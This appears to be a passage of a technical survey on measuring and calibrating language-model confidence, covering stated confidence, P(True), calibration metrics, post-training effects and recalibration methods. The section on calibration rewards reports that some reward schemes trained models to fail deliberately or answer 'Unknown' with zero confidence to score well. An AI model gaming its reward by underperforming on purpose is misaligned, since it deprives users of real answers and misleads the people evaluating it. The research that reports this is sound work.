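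Agreement measures uncertainty by how much a model's replies vary, so it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared two models' answers to 100 trivia questions with three further samples from the same model. All three extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These numbers are small, but they show that a model's samples can all agree on a wrong answer.

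### Asking the model about its answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question and then asked it whether the proposed answer was true or false. Their measure, P(True), is the probability that the model gives to "True". An evaluator can rescale it to leave out other tokens:

P(True) = P("True" | q, a) / (P("True" | q, a) + P("False" | q, a))

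Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.72 and "False" 0.18 for the answer "Nothing follows", so P(True) is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.18) = 0.80. For "Some diamonds are transparent" it gives 0.54 and 0.36, so P(True) is 0.60. The two answers cannot both be right, but their P(True) values add up to more than 1 because the model judges each answer separately. P(True) measures uncertainty as doubt about one proposed answer, and it can be high for an answer that the model would rarely write.

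Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. P(True) distinguished correct from incorrect answers, although models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Results improved when the model was shown several of its other sampled answers before judging one. They point out that the model cannot distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. P(True) is therefore better described as a judgement of an answer than as a report on how the model produced it.

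They also trained models to estimate P(IK) from the question alone, where IK stands for "I know". The training target is the share of sampled answers that are correct, which is 0.55 in the diamond example. P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint towards the solution. It measures confidence about a question, whereas P(True) measures confidence in a particular answer.

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "90%". One written number hides the probabilities of the others that the model might have written. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* recovers them by starting the figure with "0." and reading the probability of each digit d as the next token:

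stated confidence = Σ_d P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

The sum runs over the digits 0 to 9, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The 0.05 places each digit at the middle of its range. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the result is 0.88. This is a finer measure than the written digit, which would usually be 9.

The confidence a model states in an answer does not have to match how often it gives that answer. For example, a model can state 90% confidence in an answer that it gives in 55% of its replies to a question.

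### Content and confidence on three logic tasks

Lampinen and colleagues used the margin to measure whether the content of a logic problem affects how strongly a model favours its answer. They tested three base models (Chinchilla, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L), two instruction-tuned models (Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct) and 985 people recruited online. They wrote new problems so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

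The easiest task was completing a comparison. After "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are", the choices were "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". This was the believable version, which had a true conclusion. The unbelievable version began "If seas are smaller than puddles", and the nonsense version used invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps".

The next task was to judge syllogisms as valid or invalid. The syllogisms came in twelve sets of four. Those in each set used the same three nouns, with one valid and one invalid argument for each type of conclusion, believable and unbelievable. Lampinen and colleagues also made nonsense versions.

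The Wason selection task, a puzzle from 1960s psychology, was the hardest task. In one version, an organiser must check the rule that clients who go skydiving have a parachute. Each card shows a client's activity on one side and equipment on the other, and the four visible sides read "skydiving", "mountain biking", "parachute" and "wetsuit". The organiser should turn over "skydiving" and "wetsuit", because only those could reveal a skydiver without a parachute. People often choose "parachute" instead of "wetsuit". A rule about cards is neither true nor false of the world, so the comparison was between realistic rules, arbitrary ones (a plural word must go with a positive emotion) and nonsense ones (less "gluff" means more "caft").

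#### Effects on accuracy

On the comparisons, people and models were right nearly every time, and content had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. On the syllogisms it had a large effect. The published regressions imply these figures for three of the models:

| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% |
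| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% |

People and all the models did better on the Wason task with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was only marginally significant for PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2.

#### Effects on confidence

Lampinen and colleagues measured confidence by the prior-corrected margin, using the instructions and "Answer:" as the neutral prompt. They did not use this correction to choose answers on the comparison task, because it would have removed the bias they were looking for. They standardised the margins within each model before combining them, because the instruction-tuned models gave log-probabilities of much greater magnitude.

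Content did affect confidence on the comparisons. Margins were 0.61 standard deviations larger for believable conclusions than for unbelievable ones, after controlling for whether the answer was correct and how long people took. Accuracy didn't show this effect because it was nearly perfect. The difference in margins doesn't establish that content interfered with the inference, because "Puddles are smaller than seas" is a more likely phrase than its opposite whatever comes before it. That alone would widen the margin for believable conclusions and narrow it for unbelievable ones.

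On the syllogisms, margins were 0.27 standard deviations smaller when the conclusion was unbelievable. Correct answers had larger margins than wrong ones on both tasks, by 0.79 standard deviations on the comparisons and 0.50 on the syllogisms. Margins were also smaller on problems that took people longer, even after controlling for content and correctness. This suggests the margin partly tracks difficulty, but features such as unfamiliar nouns could both slow readers and make the model's answer less certain.

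On the Wason task, confidence was higher for realistic rules and lower for nonsense ones, but it was not significantly related to correctness or to people's response times. One possible reason is that the list of answers included every pair of cards in both orders. If the margin calculation treated the two orders as separate answers, the runner-up may often have been the top pair in reverse order, and a small margin would be weak evidence of doubt between different pairs.

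#### What the prior correction did

With raw likelihoods, several models called every syllogism valid. Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did not, but they accepted more arguments when the conclusions were believable. Removing the instructions before the question weakened the general bias towards "valid" and revealed strong content effects. Belief affected the answers even without the correction, so the correction did not create this effect.

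However, correcting for the neutral prompt can change which answers count as confident. The neutral prompt is the same for every syllogism, so the correction shifts the log-odds of "valid" by a constant amount. Suppose the neutral prompt favours "valid" by four to one. An argument that the model also calls valid by four to one then has a raw margin of 1.39 and a corrected margin of 0. An argument with even odds has a raw margin of 0 and a corrected margin of 1.39 in favour of "invalid", so the correction reverses which of the two answers counts as more confident.

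The journal version of the study, *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), found similar effects on accuracy in several Gemini models that were new at the time. The strongest models released since then make few errors on short syllogisms, so margins may now be more informative than accuracy on such problems.

Frohberg and Binder (2022) had already used output distributions to study counterfactual reasoning. Mondorf and Plank cite their work as an example of using a conclusion's probability to measure a model's confidence in it. Frohberg and Binder's test, CRASS, has 275 questions about what would have happened if something had been different, according to *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024). Models did considerably worse than people, particularly in highly unrealistic scenarios. This resembles the content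 effects on the logic tasks, although unrealistic scenarios may also be harder to understand.

### Scores, persistence and token probabilities

Pawitan and Holmes compared three measures of confidence on the same answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. They asked each model for a confidence score from 0 to 100, and they tested its persistence by asking it to think again and recording whether it kept its answer. For the two OpenAI models, they also recorded the probability of the answer word. The models answered 187 questions on causal judgement and 250 on formal fallacies, plus 46 statistical puzzles in the persistence test.

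On the formal fallacies, where the model had to call an argument valid or invalid, the scores and the persistence test gave almost opposite impressions:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Gave a score of 100 | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Changed answer when asked to think again | 18% | 88% | 98% |
| Second answer correct | 66% | 45% | 33% |

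GPT-4 Turbo gave full confidence ratings to all its answers and then changed most of them. It changed 98% of its wrong answers but also 83% of its right ones, so the high rate of changing wrong answers is not good evidence of skill at self-correction.

Persistence depended heavily on the prompt. On causal judgement, Mistral kept only 13% of its answers after "Please think again carefully". It kept 98% when it had just given a confidence score and was told that all answers are double-checked. The bare request may have worked as a hint that the answer was wrong, in which case persistence measures resistance to suggestion as well as confidence.

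Asking for fair betting odds did not give a clear measure of the model's confidence. In one version of the question, GPT-4o offered even odds 81% of the time, which implies a 50% chance of being right, but it then kept 96% of those answers.

Token probabilities agreed better with persistence than with the scores. The models changed their answers less often when the answer word had a higher probability, but even at a probability of about 0.9 they changed easily. The probabilities clustered near 1, with a median above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task. On causal judgement, higher scores went with lower probabilities. GPT-4o's median probability was 0.9770 when it gave a score of 95 or more and 0.9999 when it gave a lower one, and GPT-4 Turbo's medians differed in the same direction. On the formal fallacies, the two OpenAI models always gave a score of 100, so their scores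 could not correlate with probability or persistence.

Pawitan and Holmes conclude that these models have no internally coherent sense of confidence. Their results clearly show that the scores and the reactions to a challenge are poor substitutes for each other. The results are weaker evidence that the models lack a coherent internal state, because a score that never varies and a prompt that invites a change would hide such a state even if it existed.

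### Asking which of two answers is surer

A model that gives most answers the same confidence score may still be able to rank them. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a score of 0.9 on half of all questions. They instead show the model two questions with its own answers and ask which one it is more confident that it answered correctly.

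They pair each question with randomly chosen others and treat each comparison as a match between two players. A rating system then turns the wins and losses into a score for each question. In the Elo system, known from chess, the predicted chance that question i beats question j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/K))

where s_i and s_j are the current scores and K is a constant. Every question starts with the same score, and an unexpected result moves the scores more than an expected one. The Bradley–Terry model instead uses

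P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

and fits all the scores at once. If two questions have scores of 3 and 1, the first should win 75% of their comparisons. Fitting a rating system also deals with contradictions, such as a model that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 multiple-choice datasets. They dropped increasing numbers of the least confident answers and averaged the accuracy on the questions that remained. This average is higher when the confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably.

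| Model | One stated score | Stated scores from 15 samples | Relative confidence, best rating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |

Relative confidence also beat the sampling method by 1.0 point for GPT-4 and 0.8 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but was 0.1 points behind for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures depend on both the accuracy of the answers and how well the model ranks them, and combining samples can change the answers. Choosing the best of three rating systems for each model also favours relative confidence slightly, though the three gave similar results.

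The comparison depends on more than the difficulty of the questions. When GPT-4o saw only the questions and chose the one it would find harder to answer, its figure fell from 87.2% to 81.9%. That is still close to the 84.0% from a stated score, so much of the ranking may come from recognising hard questions. Asking the model to reason about the comparison first lowered the figure slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%.

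Relative scores only order a model's answers within one set of questions. Shrivastava and colleagues rescale them so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0, even if every answer is wrong. A relative score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

### Do the measures share one underlying quantity?

If all these measures were imperfect readings of a single quantity, they would rank questions in roughly the same order. Their numbers could still differ, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures differ but rank days in the same order.

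*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token-probability confidence on the same items. This average gap could be a difference of scale, but the gap was most serious where accuracy was low, first-token probabilities were spread out, and the models still stated high confidence. In those cases, stated confidence did not reflect the uncertainty shown by the probabilities.

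The confidence that small models state may rarely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

A model's stated confidence in the same answer also varies between equivalent prompts. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again with such prompts. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and the scores for 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Variation of this size is compatible with the prompts measuring the same quantity with some noise.

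Combining measures also tests whether they capture the same quantity, because if they do, combining them should do little more than reduce noise. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared sample agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for GPT-4.1 mini on 50 graduate-level science questions. Averaging the rankings produced the best calibration, but with so few questions the difference could be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from combining stated confidence with agreement.

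Researchers also disagree about which measure is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists one study that favours stated confidence over sampled probabilities, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement between samples over stated confidence. The paper shows that the ranking of measures can change with the method of comparison even when the answers are the same, so some of these disagreements may come from the methods rather than the models.

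*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides more direct evidence from the internal state of Gemma 3 27B. After the model had read a question and its options, but before it answered, this state predicted both its stated confidence and a separate calibrated confidence score. The state at the end of the question, before the options, predicted almost nothing about either. Both measures therefore seem to draw on something the model computes as it processes the options.

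The model's internal state explained 27% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what the calibrated score explained, and 45% of the variance in the calibrated score beyond what stated confidence explained. The internal state could not predict these unshared parts so well if the two measures were noisy readings of one quantity, because the unshared parts would then be mostly noise. The paper concludes that both measures are partial readings of a representation richer than a single number. That representation was only modestly related to whether the answer was correct.

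*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes two other findings from 2026. The first is that models compute stated confidence automatically while they answer, store it near the answer and retrieve it when asked. This stored information explained variation in stated confidence that token log-probabilities did not. The second, by Miao and Ungar, is that calibration and stated confidence lie along perpendicular directions in a model's internal representations. This suggests that someone could alter one without altering the other, although the two can still rise and fall together from question to question.

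The evidence suggests that confidence is several overlapping quantities rather than one. Harder questions tend to lower all the measures, so they correlate somewhat, but each is also affected by things that do not affect the others, such as competing wordings, a repeated error, or a habit of writing "90%". An evaluator who reports that a model is "more confident" on believable syllogisms should therefore name the measure, and should check a second kind before treating the result as a fact about the model in general. If a provider withholds token probabilities, outsiders cannot test whether the sampled and stated measures agree with them.

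## Checking confidence against correctness

An evaluator can test two separate properties of any confidence measure by comparing it with correctness over many questions. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of correct answers. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its overall level.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose that three models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. In this invented example, they differ only in their confidence:

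| Model | Confidence on 50 answers (45 right) | Confidence on the other 50 (25 right) | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin b a weight equal to its share of the N answers:

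ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Model C's ECE is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.89|, or 0.24. Models A and B have no gap between confidence and accuracy, so their ECE is 0.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect. Each model has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. For Model A, the right answer has higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and the two tie in 850, so the AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100, or 0.74. Model C's confidences rank the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.74. Every pair ties for Model B, so its AUROC is 0.5.

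The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better. When the evaluator groups answers that have the same confidence, the score splits into three parts:

Brier = calibration gap − separation + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The calibration gap is the average squared difference between a group's confidence and its accuracy. The separation is the average squared difference between a group's accuracy and the model's overall accuracy. The score is the calibration gap minus the separation, plus a third term that is 0.21 for all three models. Model A scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17, Model B scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and Model C scores 0.08 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. A model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 would also score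 0.25.

The best model depends on the use. Someone with time to check only half the answers would do equally well with A or C, but B would not help. Someone who wants to know how many answers are right could rely on A or B but not on C.

### Bins, sample size and accuracy

ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.72 to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.78 to another 50, of which 25 are right. If the bins are 0.1 wide, all 100 answers fall in one bin with an average confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.70, so the ECE is 0.05. If each confidence level has its own bin, the ECE is 0.23, because the model's underconfidence on the first 50 answers no longer offsets its overconfidence on the rest.

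Narrow bins can overstate miscalibration, because accuracy in a bin with few answers differs from confidence by chance. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers were spread evenly over ten bins, its expected calibration error (ECE) would still average about 0.10. With 10,000 answers, it would average about 0.01.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of Model C's pattern. The researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, with its estimated chance for each. After they removed problems that already had solutions or lacked a clear statement, 87 remained. The model settled nine of them, with computer-checked proofs.

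| Stated chance | Conjectures | Average stated chance | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

The ECE is 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 is worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 0.5 every time. But the AUROC is 0.714, and the 17 conjectures to which the model gave a chance of at least 0.75 included four of the nine successes, so a mathematician could have used the ranking to decide where to start.

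The overconfidence is beyond doubt, since the average stated chance was 61.7% and the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%. The ranking is much less certain, because with nine successes the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10. Some of the nine also had closely related proofs, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent successes. The top bin seems to break the pattern, but it contains only one conjecture.

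Evaluators also need to report accuracy beside all three scores. If a model always overestimates its chances of being right, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. For example, a model that is right 98% of the time and always reports 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.02. A model that deliberately answered every question wrongly, with 0% confidence, would have a perfect ECE and a perfect Brier score. Some training methods have produced almost exactly this behaviour.

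### What post-training does to calibration

The best-known early evidence is OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. On such questions, confidence is the probability the model gives to the option it chooses. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) used the same measure and found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on US medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

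In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison of confidence and correctness to open-ended answers and offered an explanation. They sampled 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and measured confidence by how much the replies agreed in meaning. They counted the answer as correct if the most common meaning matched the reference answer.

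Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the pretraining loss, which falls when the model gives more probability to the text that follows. Suppose that on questions where a base model gives 70% of its probability to one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by moving some probability away from the favoured meaning on all such questions. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They conjecture that pretraining makes these improvements if they are easy to learn, which requires the model to represent, before it writes the first word, how its probability is spread over the possible meanings.

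This leads to three predictions. Base models that answer directly should be calibrated. Models trained with rewards or preferences may not be calibrated, because that training has a different objective. Models that use a chain of thought should lose calibration on hard problems, because they can't predict how their answers will be distributed before working through the problem.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Base models became underconfident on mathematics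 when they used a chain of thought.

The effect on calibration depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned to imitate example replies, and that fine-tuned version after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation training uses the same loss as pretraining. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found the worst calibration after DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data in three ways and found that imitation training restored the calibration that earlier reinforcement learning had damaged. More reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy,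 but only by raising accuracy.

Rewards can encourage overconfidence. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites work reporting that when a second model supplies the rewards, it often favours confident replies whether or not they are right. Rewards can also weaken discrimination. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attributes this problem in GRPO, a common method, to comparing several answers to the same question by their rewards alone, ignoring the model's uncertainty about each.

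### Stated confidence in reasoning models

Most research on reasoning models uses stated confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had planned to use token probabilities as well, but found them heavily biased upwards once an answer had appeared in the reasoning.

A preregistered study compared 11 models from 2024 and 2025, five of them reasoning models, on six question sets. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, the hardest set with ordinary right and wrong answers, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension. Psychologists call the same pattern in people the hard–easy effect.

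Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval, which varies difficulty without changing the task. The model is given a person's sex and a minimum age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance for whatever age the model guesses. For guesses within one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the true chance was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. The true chance rose by 82 points from the hardest version to the easiest, but stated confidence rose by only 46. When confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

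The reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150. The correlation between stated and true chances was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the chat models included an 8-billion-parameter Llama and Claude Haiku 3, so model size and age may account for part of the difference.

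*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same four 32-billion-parameter systems. Every model reasoned step by step, assessed its answer, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset.

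Higher accuracy doesn't explain why the reasoning models' confidence tracks correctness better. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-Instruct was right 71.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.129, while a reasoning model built on the same system was right 72.7% of the time and had an ECE of 0.042. On another factual test, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart but still had better ECE and AUROC.

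The three exceptions were all in AUROC on multiple-choice questions. The ordinary models tended to state 95% confidence when their answer was among the options, and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the closest option. They could in effect detect a wrong answer by its absence from the options, which improved their AUROC, but their Brier scores were still worse.

Yoon and colleagues also removed parts of one model's reasoning and had it state its confidence again. Removing the passages where it explored alternatives or backtracked raised its ECE on trivia from 0.042 to 0.161, while removing the passages where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. Removing hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.109 but improved the AUROC from 0.782 to 0.837. Without the hedges, the model almost always stated 95% or 65% confidence. Both figures were too high, but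 they separated right answers from wrong ones well.

Other results seem to contradict the claim that reasoning helps. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), Mei, Zhang and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. After a second pass to find flaws in the reasoning, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth asked models how confident experts are in claims about climate and health. Longer reasoning again made the models more overconfident, but letting the model search for evidence raised accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%.

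Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, while the other two studies compared more reasoning with less. When Yoon and colleagues forced their reasoning models to continue, calibration didn't reliably improve either. Some reasoning therefore seems to help, but more adds little or nothing once the model has considered the alternatives, and may hurt where it lacks the facts. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which also scores stated confidence, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort, but was 0.121 with high effort.

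A newer model can be very well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that several models available in June 2026 overstated their accuracy by more than 20 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of agents that answer questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% and it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on that test's standard questions.

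### Recalibration

#### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair leaves the model alone and adjusts its confidence afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits by a number T, as in sampling, but the evaluator chooses the T that makes confidence fit correctness best on a set of questions with known answers. A T above 1 lowers confidence. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) notes that the method is widely used and often works better than changes to training. The same operation works on a stated confidence c, if the evaluator treats it as the probability of one of two outcomes:

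odds = c / (1 − c)

new odds = odds^(1/T)

For Model C, the best-fitting T is about 3. It lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.82 and one of 0.89 to 0.67, which halves the ECE from 0.24 to 0.12. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.74. No finite T could bring the ECE to 0, because the second group's confidence would have to fall to 0.50, and temperature scaling can't lower it that far. Platt scaling, which multiplies the odds by a constant in addition to applying a temperature, could bring Model C's ECE to 0. Neither method could make Model B's confidence separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

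Fitting the temperature T normally requires questions with known answers. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin et al., 2026) instead uses the base model as a reference, since it tends to be better calibrated than its post-trained version. An earlier method used only questions on which the two models agree, because disagreements can push T so high that the model becomes underconfident. Luo and colleagues found that including a moderate share of the disagreements can help, and their method weights each one.

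A correction that works on one task may fail on another. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) fitted Platt scaling and a more flexible method on examples from a content-moderation dataset. Both methods improved the calibration of GRPO-trained models on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest, a separate set of safe and unsafe prompts, but the two tasks are closely related. A correction that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence from 98% to 82% for the question-answering agents would make it underconfident on the portraits, where it needed no correction. The hard–easy effect causes the same problem within a single test, since one temperature can't both lower confidence on hard questions and raise it on easy ones.

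#### Calibration rewards

Developers can also train the model to state better figures. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

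Training a model with the Brier penalty as its only reward can make it less accurate. When the model's stated confidence c equals its probability p of being correct, the expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and being certain to be wrong is much easier. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model this way, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. In some runs, models learned to answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

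If the penalty is doubled and the reward for a right answer stays the same, a model benefits from failing deliberately only on questions it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Compared with rewarding correctness alone, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, in a test that required facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues used the single penalty, which kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. An evaluator who looked only at calibration could have preferred the model trained with the doubled penalty, even though it had learned to fail deliberately.

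Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a similar test, and then evaluated it on six other datasets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics. All the confidence figures are ones the model stated.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tasks: accuracy | Other tasks: ECE | Other tasks: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
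| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that was right 63.0% of the time and always stated 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures measured after training for correctness alone. ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose, but ECE worsened on the other tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

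Training with the calibration reward roughly halved the base model's ECE on the new tasks, but at 0.21 it was still seven times the ECE on HotpotQA. The model's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones transferred almost completely, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the new tasks and 0.69 on HotpotQA. The model had apparently learned something general about which of its answers were doubtful, but not how often such answers would be right on unfamiliar tasks.

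The base model's ECE of 0.53 is compatible with the good calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in base models, because they measured agreement between samples rather than a confidence written by the model. Pretraining shapes the distribution that the samples come from, but it doesn't directly teach a model to write a number that describes that distribution.

### Calibration and the quality of reasoning

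A calibrated model can still reason badly. Suppose a model labels a syllogism valid if its conclusion is believable and invalid otherwise, and this rule gives the right answer for 70 of 100 syllogisms. If the model gives each answer a confidence of 0.70, its ECE is 0, even though its answers don't depend on whether the conclusions follow from the premises. The ECE also changes with the mix of syllogisms. On a second test where the rule is right for only 30 of 100, the same confidence gives an ECE of 0.40.

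Confidence that separates correct answers from incorrect ones doesn't establish good reasoning. A model may have memorized the answers to half of the questions and be guessing the rest. It can then have high confidence in the first group, low confidence in the second, and an excellent AUROC without working anything out.

A model that reasons well can also be miscalibrated. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models write a chain of thought on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the other answers by only a modest margin. Suppose that on every problem 60% of a model's chains reach the right answer and the rest reach different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always right, but confidence measured by agreement between samples is only 0.60, so the ECE is 0.40. Sharpening the distribution with a T below 1 would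 correct the confidence without changing any answers.

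## Confidence during a chain of reasoning

Once a model has written "so the argument is valid", it needs no further reasoning to give "valid" as its final answer. The probability of that answer will be close to 1 whether the reasoning was right or wrong. This is why Michael and colleagues found token probabilities biased upwards. To learn about the reasoning, an evaluator has to look at probabilities from earlier in the chain or compare many chains.

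### One chain and the average over chains

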